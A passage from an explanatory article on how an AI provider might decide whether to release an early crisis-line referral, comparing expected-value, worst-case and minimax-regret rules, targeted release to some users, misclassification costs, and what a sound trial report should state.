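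An *expected-value* rule uses the provider's best guess of the average number of harms the referral would cause. The average is enough because the formula is linear in *c*. If the provider expects 75 harms, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two outcomes, it should release the referral at any weight up to 2.33. The rule's weakness is that no trial can check the guess.

Under a *worst-case* rule, the provider assumes the highest number of caused harms, 200, and releases the referral only if the weight is at most 1.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the result depends on what the provider compares its losses with. The limit of 1.5 comes from comparing release with keeping the present safeguard. If the provider instead asks how much worse off users could be than if everyone got the referral, the worst case is the one in which the referral causes only 35 harms, and the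 provider releases it at any weight up to 3.9.

Under a *minimax-regret* rule, the provider picks the option that could turn out worse than the other by the smaller amount. At a weight of 1.6, releasing the referral could be worse than holding it back by up to 20 prevented harms, while holding it back could be worse than releasing it by up to 79. The provider therefore releases it. At a weight of 2, the figures are 100 and 65, so the provider holds it back.

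| Rule | Number of caused harms that decides | Highest weight at which the provider releases |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, compared with the present safeguard | 200 | 1.5 |
| Minimax regret | 117.5 | 1.85 |
| Expected value, with a guess of 75 | 75 | 2.33 |

The minimax-regret rule depends on the midpoint of the range, where the largest possible regrets from the two choices balance. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a similar midpoint rule for outcomes that come in degrees. If the provider had not analysed vulnerable users separately, the range would have been 0 to 200 and the cut-off 2 instead of 1.85. Sarvet and Stensrud also note that minimising regret departs from classical decision theory, in which the goal is to maximise expected value.

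The choice of rule can matter in real decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive test for seriously ill patients. Which patients they would have tested depended substantially on the weight and the comparison they used.

### Giving the change to only some users

The provider could also give the early referral only to the 9,000 users who have never been in hospital for a mental health crisis, and keep the present safeguard for the 1,000 who have. The total would then be 165 harms, with 45 among the 9,000 and 120 among the 1,000.

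| Who gets the referral | Total harms | Harms caused | Harms prevented | Break-even weight in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 35 to 200 | 135 to 300 | 1.5 |
| Only the 9,000 others | 165 | 0 to 45 | 135 to 180 | 4 |

Targeting the referral is better than releasing it to everyone if a caused harm counts at least as much as a prevented one. For any weight up to 4, targeting is also better than releasing it to nobody, even in the worst case. People who disagree about the weight can therefore often agree on what to do. Dawid and Senn would make the same choice, because they would give each group whichever option is better for it on average. This fits the result in Sarvet and Stensrud's rejoinder that data can prove a change harms someone only when the change raises the average harm in some group. A provider will usually gain more from looking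 for such groups than from debating the exact value of *w*.

The targeted release may still cause up to 45 harms. To rule these out, the provider would have to find out which of the 9,000 users respond badly, or make an assumption it can't test.

Misclassification reduces the gain from targeting. Suppose the provider correctly identifies 800 of the 1,000 vulnerable users but also labels 900 of the others as vulnerable, and that these mistakes are unrelated to how people respond. Compared with releasing the referral to everyone, withholding it from the 800 avoids 28 harms (800 × 3.5%), but withholding it from the 900 adds 13.5 (900 × 1.5%). The total is about 186 harms, compared with 165 under perfect classification. If the provider correctly identified the same 800 but wrongly excluded more than about 1,870 others, targeting would be worse than releasing the referral to everyone.

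To sort users, the provider also has to ask people in distress about their psychiatric history or infer it from their messages. Some will lie or leave, and a leak of the answers could hurt the people who gave them. The trial can't measure the effect of asking, because the provider asked users in both halves of the trial. It could measure that effect by asking only a random half of new users.

Targeting also treats people unequally. The users at greatest risk keep the old safeguard, under which 12% of them come to harm, and the referral might have spared up to 120 of them. Excluding them is a stopgap until the provider finds something that works better. The provider could also explain the trial results to these users and let them choose, although a choice made during a crisis may not reflect what they would normally want. Discrimination law may limit what the provider can do with health information.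 If the provider infers vulnerability from messages, it should check whether it makes more mistakes with some groups, such as people writing in a second language.

With only 5,000 users in each arm, chance could also explain the rise in harm among vulnerable users. The provider could withhold the referral from most of them for now and run a larger trial with those who agree to take part.

### What a sound report contains

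A report on the early referral should let readers check the decision and make a different one if they would use another weight.

| What to state | For the early referral |
|---|---|
| The comparison | A fixed reply with the crisis line's number, against the safeguard in place when the study began |
| The harm and the period | A death or overnight hospital stay resulting from a mental health crisis within 90 days |
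| The harm rates | 3% without the change and 2% with it, with confidence intervals |
| The bounds | 35 to 200 harms caused and 135 to 300 prevented per 10,000 users, with allowance for sampling error |
| The assumptions | Users don't affect one another, and the provider finds harms equally well in both halves of the trial |
| Groups that did worse | Users with an earlier hospital stay, whose harm rate rose from 12% to 15.5% |
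| The undetermined share | 165 of the 200 harms that occur with the change, which it may or may not have caused |
| The decision | The weight, the rule and who will get the change |

The most common mistake that readers can spot without seeing the data is probably reading "no average harm" as "nobody harmed". People can make the same mistake about outputs. The drops in substandard responses that OpenAI reported for its October 2025 update are net changes, so they don't show how many responses the update made worse.

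Readers can check that the number of harms prevented minus the number caused equals the fall in total harms. They should be suspicious of an exact number of caused harms, because a trial alone can almost never provide one. A company that reports one has probably assumed that its change hurts nobody, or has mistaken a precise estimate of the average effect for a precise estimate of the split.

The weight is harder to check, because no data can show that it is wrong. A provider that has already seen the worst-case cut-off of 1.5 can choose 1.4 if it wants to release the change and 1.6 if it doesn't. It should publish the weight and the rule before the trial begins.
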